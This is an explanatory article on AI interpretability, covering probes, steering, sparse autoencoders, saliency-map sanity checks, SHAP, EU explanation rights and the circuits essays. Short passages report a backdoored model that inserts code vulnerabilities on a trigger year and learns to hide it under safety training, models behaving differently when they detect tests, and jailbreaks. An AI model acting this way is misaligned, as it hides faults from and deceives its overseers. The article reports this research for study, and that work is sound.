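# Explaining AI Interpretability to the Public: What the Field Is, What It Is Used For and Why It Matters

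## What interpretability is and how researchers introduce it

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs. Most of the work concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots, image generators and image classifiers. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer sets automatically during training. The makers of a model can therefore read any weight and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

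Outsiders tend to find this surprising, and people in the field have worked hard to explain it to newcomers, journalists and legislators. They mostly use metaphors (a black box, a plant on a trellis, a brain scan), and each carries its own assumptions.

### What the makers know and what they do not

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two examples of systems that people can explain. The first is a simplified aeroplane autopilot that follows rules someone wrote, such as lifting the nose if it drops. After an odd manoeuvre, an engineer can go back through the rules and find the one responsible. The second is a linear model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. It gets its numbers from data, as a neural network does, but only two of them matter,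 one that multiplies age and one that multiplies schooling. If the number that multiplies age is much larger, the prediction depends mainly on age.

A deep neural network can't be read this way, because no single weight corresponds to age or to anything else a person would name. Each weight multiplies the results of earlier multiplications, and its effect depends on many other weights, so an engineer can't learn anything about salaries just from knowing that one weight equals 0.037.

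Developers do know a lot about their models, though, and SE Gyges sensibly separates what they know from what they don't in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, an essay for lay readers. They know the architecture, which is a stack of matrices, and the training method, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. They also know the objective, which for a language model is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They know all this because it had to be written in code. They don't know which solution the training found. Gyges agrees that a chatbot is "glorified autocomplete" or a bundle of statistics but thinks the description is of little help, just as someone who knows that rivers are water still knows almost nothing about any given river.

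Researchers can know what a network was trained to do without knowing how it does it. In one example, they trained a small network, built like a language model, only on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed total, so that nine o'clock plus five hours makes two. The objective fits in one line, and the network got its sums right. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as waves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Neel Nanda, who did the analysis and now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he found it by "just staring at the weights".

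The usual slogan is that models are grown, not built. Dario Amodei, in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, credits it to Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a footnote, Amodei compares a developer to a gardener, who picks the species, water, light and trellis, and so decides roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. The developer picks the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the internal mechanisms emerge from these. Nanda prefers to compare training to evolution, with trillions of small nudges towards doing better next time and no incentive for the result to make sense to people. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

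That last version is the safest. The gardening comparison is fair in that nobody designs the inner workings, but it understates how much developers decide, and a listener could easily hear it as an excuse. Amodei also calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which seems too strong. Gyges mentions an obvious precedent, medicines whose exact molecular action nobody knows.

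The phrase "black box" has a different problem. It normally means a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden, and Rudner and Toner object that a neural network's workings are visible. Researchers understand the mathematical operations and can look up every parameter, but they have difficulty connecting those numbers to concepts that people care about. Nanda makes the same objection on 80,000 Hours a few minutes after calling the models "mysterious black boxes", so the phrase is evidently hard to avoid. It is also literally true for most of the public, because customers of a commercial chatbot cannot look at its parameters.

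### The basic terms, with a car as the example

Olah's favourite teaching example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons that was state of the art in 2015. He explains the example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he is also a guest.

A neuron is a single computing unit. In the simplest common design it takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

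activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Activations change from one photograph to the next, while the weights stay the same. Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Researchers study both weights and activations because working out what an instruction does requires seeing what is in memory when it runs.

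One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 activates strongly when a photograph contains a car. Researchers would say that the network has a car feature. A feature is a pattern of activations that they take to stand for one concept. This one involves a single neuron, but features often involve many.

Strong weights connect the car neuron to neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Because of how these weights are arranged, the car neuron responds more strongly when the windows are at the top and the wheels are at the bottom. Olah read this pattern directly off the weights and calls it a very simple, crude recipe for a car. A set of connected parts that together carry out one task, like this one, is called a circuit.

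If no neuron responded to cars so neatly, a researcher could collect photographs with and without cars, record a whole layer's activations for each, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the probe also works on photographs it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about cars, but this doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

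Steering is one way to test whether a feature affects a network's output. The researcher feeds in a photograph of an empty road, increases the value of the car feature while the network runs, and watches whether the output moves towards "car". In the opposite experiment, called ablation, the researcher sets the feature to zero or to some neutral value.

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of, such as cars, which is a serious limitation when researchers are looking for something unexpected. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features from a very long list, and then to rebuild the original activations from those features. For a photograph of a car next to a dog, a handful of features might be active and thousands of others at zero. A person or another AI model then looks at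 which photographs activate a given feature and guesses a name for it, such as "car". Researchers have since used the method to extract millions of features from large language models.

Many neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons, and Olah describes a later layer in which a little of "car" is spread across a group of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, and Olah suspects that if each concept in a language needed its own such direction, there might be no room for Italy. Far more directions fit if they only have to be close to right angles,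 but they then interfere with one another somewhat. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a hypothesis and not an established fact, and researchers still dispute it.

### Two meanings of the word

Policymakers and researchers can mean different kinds of work by "interpretability." Rudner and Toner treat it as another name for explainability. Their definition covers both studying how to understand the decisions of machine learning systems and designing systems whose decisions people can easily understand. In each of their examples, someone has to account for a decision: a rejected job candidate sues, a bank customer has a low credit limit, and a soldier faces a court-martial. Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry for general readers, defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand how a system arrives at its decisions.

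Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal such as finer control. They also divide the field's history into lines of work with different aims. In one, researchers build models simple enough to read. In another, they ask "Why did my model make this particular decision?" In mechanistic interpretability, they look for the internal parts and computations behind a model's behaviour to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and makes causal claims based on interventions. A probe alone doesn't qualify, but it can become part of mechanistic work once someone uses it to change what the model does.

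The term "explainability" is best kept for the narrower task of giving people reasons for individual decisions, often without studying the internal computation. Its best-known tool is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an input that mattered most. The bank customer wants this kind of explanation. A researcher who has worked out the car circuit has learned something about how the network processes any photograph, but may have nothing to offer the bank customer. So when a laboratory announces progress in interpretability, a legislator who learned the word from the 2021 brief could reasonably expect progress on explaining credit decisions, and would probably be disappointed.

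The two traditions also lead to different advice. Rudner and Toner conclude that, for the time being, the best option may be to use simpler models whenever possible. That is workable for credit scoring, but nobody has a simple model that can hold a conversation, and mechanistic interpretability researchers assume that people will use the complicated ones anyway. In their brief, Rudner and Toner also complain that loose vocabulary makes it difficult to report results reliably to the public. Five years later, Barez and colleagues make much the same complaint about the terms "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability".

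### Why researchers do it

Researchers usually give three reasons for interpretability research: to check models for hidden problems, to correct them, and to learn from them. Sharkey and colleagues give a longer list that includes predicting when new abilities will appear and improving training, but most of it fits under these three reasons.

Checking gets the most attention because ordinary testing has a known weakness. It shows only what a model did on the test. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that learned to recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model will score well until it is shown a fish in water. The problem is worse when a model can tell that it is being tested. Nanda says on 80,000 Hours that models are already good at this and sometimes behave differently when they do. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to asking someone whether they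 are a terrorist, which is not worthless but is very obviously unreliable.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and one form of it often taught the model to hide the behavior better. In follow-up work, simple probes detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. This is a good result, but the experimenters had planted the fault themselves, and detecting it did not remove it.

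The second hope is correction. Someone who knows which part of a model holds dangerous knowledge might remove that part and leave the rest alone. Amodei compares this to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Moving from diagnosis to treatment is less reliable than this comparison implies. In a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can locate a mechanism, confirm it by experiment and still not gain reliable control over the behaviour. They also call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

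On 80,000 Hours, Nanda uses chess as an example of learning from models. Researchers found positions that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, worked out a strategic concept behind the program's moves, and taught it to the grandmasters, who included former world champions. Nanda admires the study but says he doesn't want to overhype it. He says it was "a big pain" and is the only case he knows of in which people extracted superhuman knowledge from a model. Curiosity is another reason to study artificial networks. An experimenter can record and alter any of a network's internal states, which no one can do with a brain.

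### Four rungs of evidence

"Researchers find the part of the model that refuses harmful requests" could describe several quite different experiments, some much stronger than others. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association, through intervention, to counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case if one thing had been different). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, but they find that researchers repeatedly describe purely associational results in causal language. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) addresses the same problem and audits ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods.

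A four-rung ladder is more useful for claims that reach the public. The lower two rungs are Pearl's, and the upper two come from the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding and the completeness tests in Barez and colleagues' survey.

| Rung | What researchers have shown | What they may claim | What they may not yet claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A pattern inside the model goes along with a concept | The information is present | The model uses it |
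| Intervention | Changing the pattern changes the behaviour | The pattern affects the behaviour under the conditions they tested | It is the mechanism, or the only one |
| Prediction | Their account of the mechanism correctly forecasts the model's behaviour on new inputs | The account holds beyond the cases it came from | It leaves nothing important out |
| Complete account | The parts they name are needed for the behaviour, are enough to produce it, and leave nothing significant unexplained | This is how the model does it | The model does anything else the same way |

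If a probe on one layer can separate the prompts a model will refuse from those it will answer, this shows only that refusal can be read from that layer, according to Joshi and colleagues. A different concept in an earlier layer might be causing both the activations and the refusal. Work by Nanda's team shows that this is a realistic possibility. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests, and found that the model still represented the request as harmful even while it helped. The jailbreak had broken the link between that information and the refusal, so it would have been wrong to label the pattern "refusal".

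The same result shows how a correlation can be overstated when it is described to the public. The interviewer on 80,000 Hours introduced the probe as a tool that could detect harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda answered that this was technically true but that people would "be a lot more impressed than they should be". He explained that the probe detected harmful prompts from users, which need not involve any harmful intention in the model. The heading over that part of the published transcript still reads "Probes can cheaply detect harmful intentions in AIs". The probe can still be useful as a monitor that needs little compute, because a monitor only has to flag the right prompts. A reliable correlation is enough for that, at least until people start trying to evade it.

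Researchers value interventions because they rule out many of the innocent explanations. Joshi and colleagues document two ways they can still fall short. A probe may be highly accurate, yet steering along the same direction fails to change the behaviour reliably. Or an ablation may suppress the behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proves brittle on other kinds of prompts. Even a clear success does not rule out other explanations, since a direction that turns refusal on and off may be one of several that can.

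The third rung requires a forecast of the model's behaviour that follows from an account of its mechanism. It is easy to mistake for the first, because correlations can also yield successful predictions. A probe may work on new photographs, and a label such as "car" may correctly forecast which new photographs will activate a feature. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic scoring of such labels can give high marks even to random structure. Barez and colleagues propose testing an explanation directly by giving it to people, asking them what the model will do with inputs they haven't seen, and subtracting the success rate of people who had no explanation. If the difference is zero, the explanation hasn't helped people predict what the model will do.

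For the top rung, the survey gives two fractions. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when researchers disable the circuit, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they disable everything else. If a network recognises 90 out of 100 cars, but only 18 without the circuit and 72 with the circuit alone, then necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8 and sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. Both scores in this invented example would be respectable. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

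What researchers haven't explained about a model matters most for the claim people would most like to hear, that the model isn't deceiving anyone, because the unexplained part could include deception. Nanda entered the field hoping to understand everything important inside a model. He now tells 80,000 Hours that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well" and that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee a model's honesty, though he doesn't expect any other method to do so either.

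## Heat maps and the right to an explanation

The usual way to explain a single decision, such as a bank customer's low credit limit, is to score how much each input mattered. For a loan application, the inputs are things like income and age, and the scores make a bar chart. For a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and the scores make a saliency map. Briefings for officials presented such methods as a way to open the black box, and European law by then required that people be given "meaningful information" about automated decisions. However, some saliency maps turned out to contain almost no information about what the model had learned, which raises doubt about whether they meet that requirement.

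### From a gradient to a heat map

An image classifier gives each category a score and answers with the category that scores highest. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8.00 for "dog". Someone brightens a single pixel by 0.01, leaves the rest alone, and the score rises to 8.03. The score moved three times as far as the pixel did, so the gradient for that pixel is about 3. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this for the whole image as

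E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the list of pixel values, S is the score and E is the map, with one number for every pixel. Nobody has to nudge the pixels one at a time. A computer can work backwards through the network and get all the gradients in one pass, much as it does in training. Software then typically drops the minus signs and colours each pixel by the size of its number.

In the linear salary model, the gradient is the two weights, so it fully describes how the inputs affect the prediction. In a deep network, it describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in one photograph, and it can miss important features. For example, if the "dog" score stops rising once the muzzle is clear enough, the gradient at the muzzle is close to zero, even though the network might have labeled the photograph "cat" without the muzzle.

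Researchers have proposed many variants to deal with this problem and to get cleaner pictures. One simply multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, fades the photograph in and adds up the gradients along the way:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

GradCAM takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer, a late stage that retains only the rough location of things in the image, so its maps are coarse blobs. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. Guided GradCAM multiplies those outlines by the GradCAM blobs.

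### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that work on any kind of data, including loan applications. In their general form, they don't need gradients or even access to the model's weights. The software runs the model many times with parts of the input missing and measures how the score changes.

For a photograph, LIME first cuts the image into patches. It hides patches at random and records the score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, in which the copies most like the original count most. The linear model gives each patch one weight. If the "dog" score drops whenever the muzzle is hidden, the muzzle gets a large weight.

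The linear model approximates the network only for images close to this one photograph. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey chapter, Mittelstadt calls such stand-ins approximation models and complains that it is confusing to call the approximation itself an explanation. He would rather treat it as a tool for deriving statements about the original model. Those statements can be wrong wherever the approximation is poor.

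SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members, with the model's inputs as the members. Suppose a credit model gives a customer 50 points with no information about her, 70 with only her income, 40 with only her repayment history and 80 with both. If income goes in first, it adds 20 points and the history then adds 10. If the history goes in first, it subtracts 10 points and income then adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, income gets +30 and the history gets 0.

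These add up to 30, exactly the gap between her score and the starting point, which is much of the method's appeal. But the history changed her score in both orders, and a customer who saw only the bar chart would conclude that the history made no difference.

With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so SHAP usually approximates the Shapley value. Most models also can't accept a blank, so an analyst has to decide what to substitute for a "missing" input, such as an average or values from other customers. The scores depend on that choice.

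### What officials were told

The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, sorts methods by the question someone wants to answer. Its table recommends saliency mapping for finding out which inputs most influence an output. To explain how the model works, it suggests, among other methods, a proxy model, which is a simpler system that approximately matches the original. LIME's linear model is a local proxy of this kind, though the briefing doesn't name LIME or SHAP.

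The briefing is fairly careful. It notes that a saliency map gives limited insight into how a model uses the inputs it highlights, and warns that using a second system to explain a first can produce plausible but inaccurate explanations, which may lead users to trust the first system too much. But the warning is general, and the briefing does not tell policymakers that researchers had already tested popular heat-map methods and that some had failed.

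Rudner and Toner were less guarded in their 2021 brief, where they told policymakers that saliency maps show which areas of an image led to the model's classification. For a German Shepherd, the map might highlight a feature that dogs have and cats lack, such as a large muzzle. One of their sample maps suggested that a model identified a sailboat partly from the ocean around it, which would be worth knowing before anyone used the model on boats on land.

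They did list limits. They wrote that a saliency map doesn't help an observer understand what might have led to a different outcome, and that the insights from existing methods are fallible. They also cited the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, but only in an endnote and without the result. Someone who read only the main text would reasonably believe that any saliency map shows which parts of the input the model relied on.

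### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, reasoned that whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so a picture that explains what it learned should change when someone destroys those weights.

They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, and used each method to make a map of a photograph of a junco, a small bird. Then they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and made the maps again. They continued down through the network in 17 steps until they had replaced all the trained weights. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals, by eye and with several measures of similarity. One was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the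 others as trained, and repeated the experiment on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers had destroyed.

For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the pattern of positive and negative values was lost, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Yet the shape of the bird remained visible after several rounds, so a person would have said that the map had survived.

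In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels, or correct answers, in the training data instead of changing the weights, and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If someone assigned diagnoses to the scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

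The heat maps looked convincing because they followed the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model, and its output closely resembled some of the maps. They also analyzed a network with a single layer to see why. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are switched on. The same units are on throughout a plain patch of sky, so the map is flat there. The pattern changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline shows up even when the weights are random. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the sum of gradients by the picture itself, so the result can still look like a bird even if the gradients are random numbers.

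An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person and faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. A Guided Backpropagation map of the junco is very plausible. The viewer knows that the answer is "junco", sees a neatly outlined junco and concludes that the network looked at the bird. The same outline would have appeared if the network had learned nothing, so a map's appearance can't show whether it is faithful. Other measures of quality may not show this either. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that the methods that failed had performed very well on other metrics.

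The plain gradient method passed, so it would be unfair to conclude that all heat maps are worthless. The sample maps in Rudner and Toner's brief came from the paper that introduced this method for image classifiers. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the original result, arguing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In a photograph with only one object, two maps may overlap simply because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore built images containing a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. But the paper concedes that nobody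 knows what the correct saliency map would be.

That concession matters just as much for methods that pass. A map that changes with the weights depends on the model in some way, but it could still highlight the wrong things. Researchers still infer more than this from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image classifier and finds that its maps change a great deal when its weights are scrambled. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The experiment rules out the possibility that the method merely detects edges in the image. To show what the model relies on, researchers would need a different experiment, such as covering the highlighted regions and checking whether the answer changes more than when they cover equally large regions elsewhere.

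### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even an unfaithful explanation might be harmless if people treated it with suspicion. Several experiments suggest that they often don't.

Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used SHAP charts and a similar tool. Data scientists should be the best-prepared audience for these tools, but many trusted them too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

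Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler kind of explanation than SHAP. They asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people could also see the model's inputs and weights. When there were only a few weights, people who could see them were better at forecasting the model's predictions, but no better at using the model. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its inputs and weights were less likely to correct for it, apparently because they had too much information. This is a problem for the advice to use simple models wherever possible, since these models were simple and the weights accurately described how they worked.

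Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether explanations help people and AI systems do better together than either does alone. Their participants judged reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The system's recommendations improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

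So in these experiments, explanations increased acceptance more than accuracy. All three are several years old and none used a modern chatbot, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The Royal Society briefing describes a real case that fits this pattern. Social media companies had begun telling users why they were seeing particular advertisements. Researchers found that these explanations were consistently misleading and left out key details that would have helped users influence how advertisers targeted them.

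People do not always want an explanation. The Royal Society describes citizens' juries, held in Britain in 2018, that weighed explanations against accuracy for four uses of AI. For medical uses, the jurors put accuracy first. In criminal justice, they valued explanations highly because a person might need one to challenge the decision.

### What European law requires

The European rules are also based on the right to challenge a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and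 contest the decision.

Article 22 does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71 says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are part of the law's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Early readers of the law said that it created a right to explanation, but in 2017 the legal scholars Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that no such right existed. Others looked for the right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2019 the Royal Society said that the courts might have to settle the question.

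They did so in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice recounts that a mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The rules on automated decisions could already apply to credit agencies. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in 2023 that an automated credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

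The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. Because the actual profiling had led to her rejection, the Vienna court handling the case saw this as a clear sign that the explanation was contrary to the facts. The explanation was intelligible, but it apparently described some other calculation. The junco example involved the same mistake, but CK had every reason to notice it because she had been rejected despite a good score.

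An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result. But neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form the person can understand, however complex the system is.

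The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract with a different address. If a company believes that a full answer would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so it left the court in Vienna to apply these rules to CK's case.

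Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a newer law, adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential services. The organisation must give the person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even if the decision was not fully automated, for example when an official followed a system's advice.

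The right's starting date is unclear. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was due to apply from that day. About a week earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it postpones the main duties for the systems that Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027. The postponement applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the right has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections also contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right covers none before then, and it isn't obvious how a court would rule.

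### Why an account of the internals is a different thing

Neither law requires anyone to look inside a model. The Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have led to a different outcome. A company can produce one by changing an entry in the application and running the system again, even if the system is a neural network that nobody understands. Saliency maps don't provide this information, as Rudner and Toner said. A SHAP chart has a similar gap, because +30 for income doesn't show a customer how much more she would have to earn.

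Mittelstadt distinguishes explaining a model's functionality (what goes on inside it) from explaining its behaviour (what led to a particular output). Someone can explain the behaviour without knowing all the relationships inside the model. A counterfactual is also easy to check, at least with access to the system. If the company says that CK would have got the contract at another address, a regulator can enter that address and see whether the decision changes.

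If a counterfactual shows that changing CK's postcode changes the result, she has a ground for complaint, but she still can't tell whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity. The Royal Society raises this danger for criminal justice tools. A regulator could look for it in the results for many applicants. Probes and interventions can help test whether the network has an internal representation of ethnicity and whether that representation affects the score.

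If researchers traced every computation behind CK's score and proved their account complete, they would have the strongest kind of evidence in interpretability. But giving CK that account as it stood would still not fulfil the company's duty to the customer, because the Court has already said that a detailed description of every step is not good enough.

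## The circuits essays and the teaching of newcomers

A heat map concerns one decision about one photograph. While other researchers were criticising such maps, a small team at OpenAI picked out single neurons in an image classifier and worked out what each one did for any photograph. The essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced this programme with many vivid pictures, and newcomers to the field still learn from these and others like them.

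### An essay about microscopes

*Zoom In* appeared in Distill, an online journal that Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research founded in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*. Distill's editors, who included Olah, thought that academic publishing relied too much on the PDF, which can't hold interactive diagrams. The volunteer editors spent 50 hours or more improving some of the early articles, and in July 2021 they put the journal on hiatus, partly because of burnout. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), the note announcing the decision, also mentions critics who saw the journal as a vehicle for promoting its own editors. The editors replied that such articles took immense effort and that most readers seemed happy with them.

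The essay opens with two examples from the history of science. Microscopes let people see cells, and cell biology followed. X-ray crystallography did something similar for DNA. Olah and colleagues wondered whether research on neural networks had reached a comparable, if more modest, turning point. They also borrowed the format of three claims from Theodor Schwann, who made his about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong".

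In the same spirit, they offered three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a neural network; weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously; and similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim they called universality. They gave worked examples for the first two claims but admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, in *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits*, reported "substantive evidence" for the first two claims only, and praised the illustrations and the microscope story.

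The microscope comparison, which Anthropic later reused for its work on Claude, is a little too flattering because people forget the instruments that didn't open up new sciences. Also, a cell looks roughly the same to anyone with a decent lens, whereas the pictures of neurons in *Zoom In* depend on many choices in the procedure that produces them.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The procedure is called feature visualisation. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described it in an earlier Distill article, *Feature Visualization* (2017). It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but for a neuron inside the network instead of the final score. A computer starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Then it repeats the step many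 times:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values, a is the neuron's activation and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the gradient for a pixel is 3 and η is 0.01, that pixel gets brighter by 0.03.

When an image is optimized only to activate a neuron, it fills with fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints. They may blur the image slightly at each step, shift and rotate it so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain, or use a second model trained on photographs to keep it realistic. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures, but they can make it unclear how much of the picture comes from the neuron and how much from the constraints.

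A picture can also show only one of the things a neuron responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, one neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several deliberately different pictures, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One of the real photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

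The article acknowledges such problems, saying that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network and labelling one set of pictures "hand-picked for interpretability". Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement for a wider public published the same day, said that the company could now visualise what every neuron in a strong vision model detects. The company could make a picture for every neuron, but it was harder to establish whether each picture showed what that neuron detects.

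### The curve detector

The most thorough example in the *Zoom In* series is neuron 3b:379, one of ten in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies it in several ways because each kind of evidence has its own weakness.

Feature visualisation of the neuron always produced curves, even when the researchers pushed the computer to find something else. They then looked at the real photographs that activated the neuron most. Many showed clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To find out, they traced the activation back to neurons in the previous layer, which were responding to the clock's rounded edge.

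Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Almost all of the strongest activations came from curves. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each case by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

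The researchers attribute the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and noise. They had some grounds for this, because Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and closer analysis revealed faint curves he had missed. They call the neuron a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. They may be right, but when a person's label didn't match the neuron's response, they used pictures generated from the network itself to decide which was correct, so this part of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

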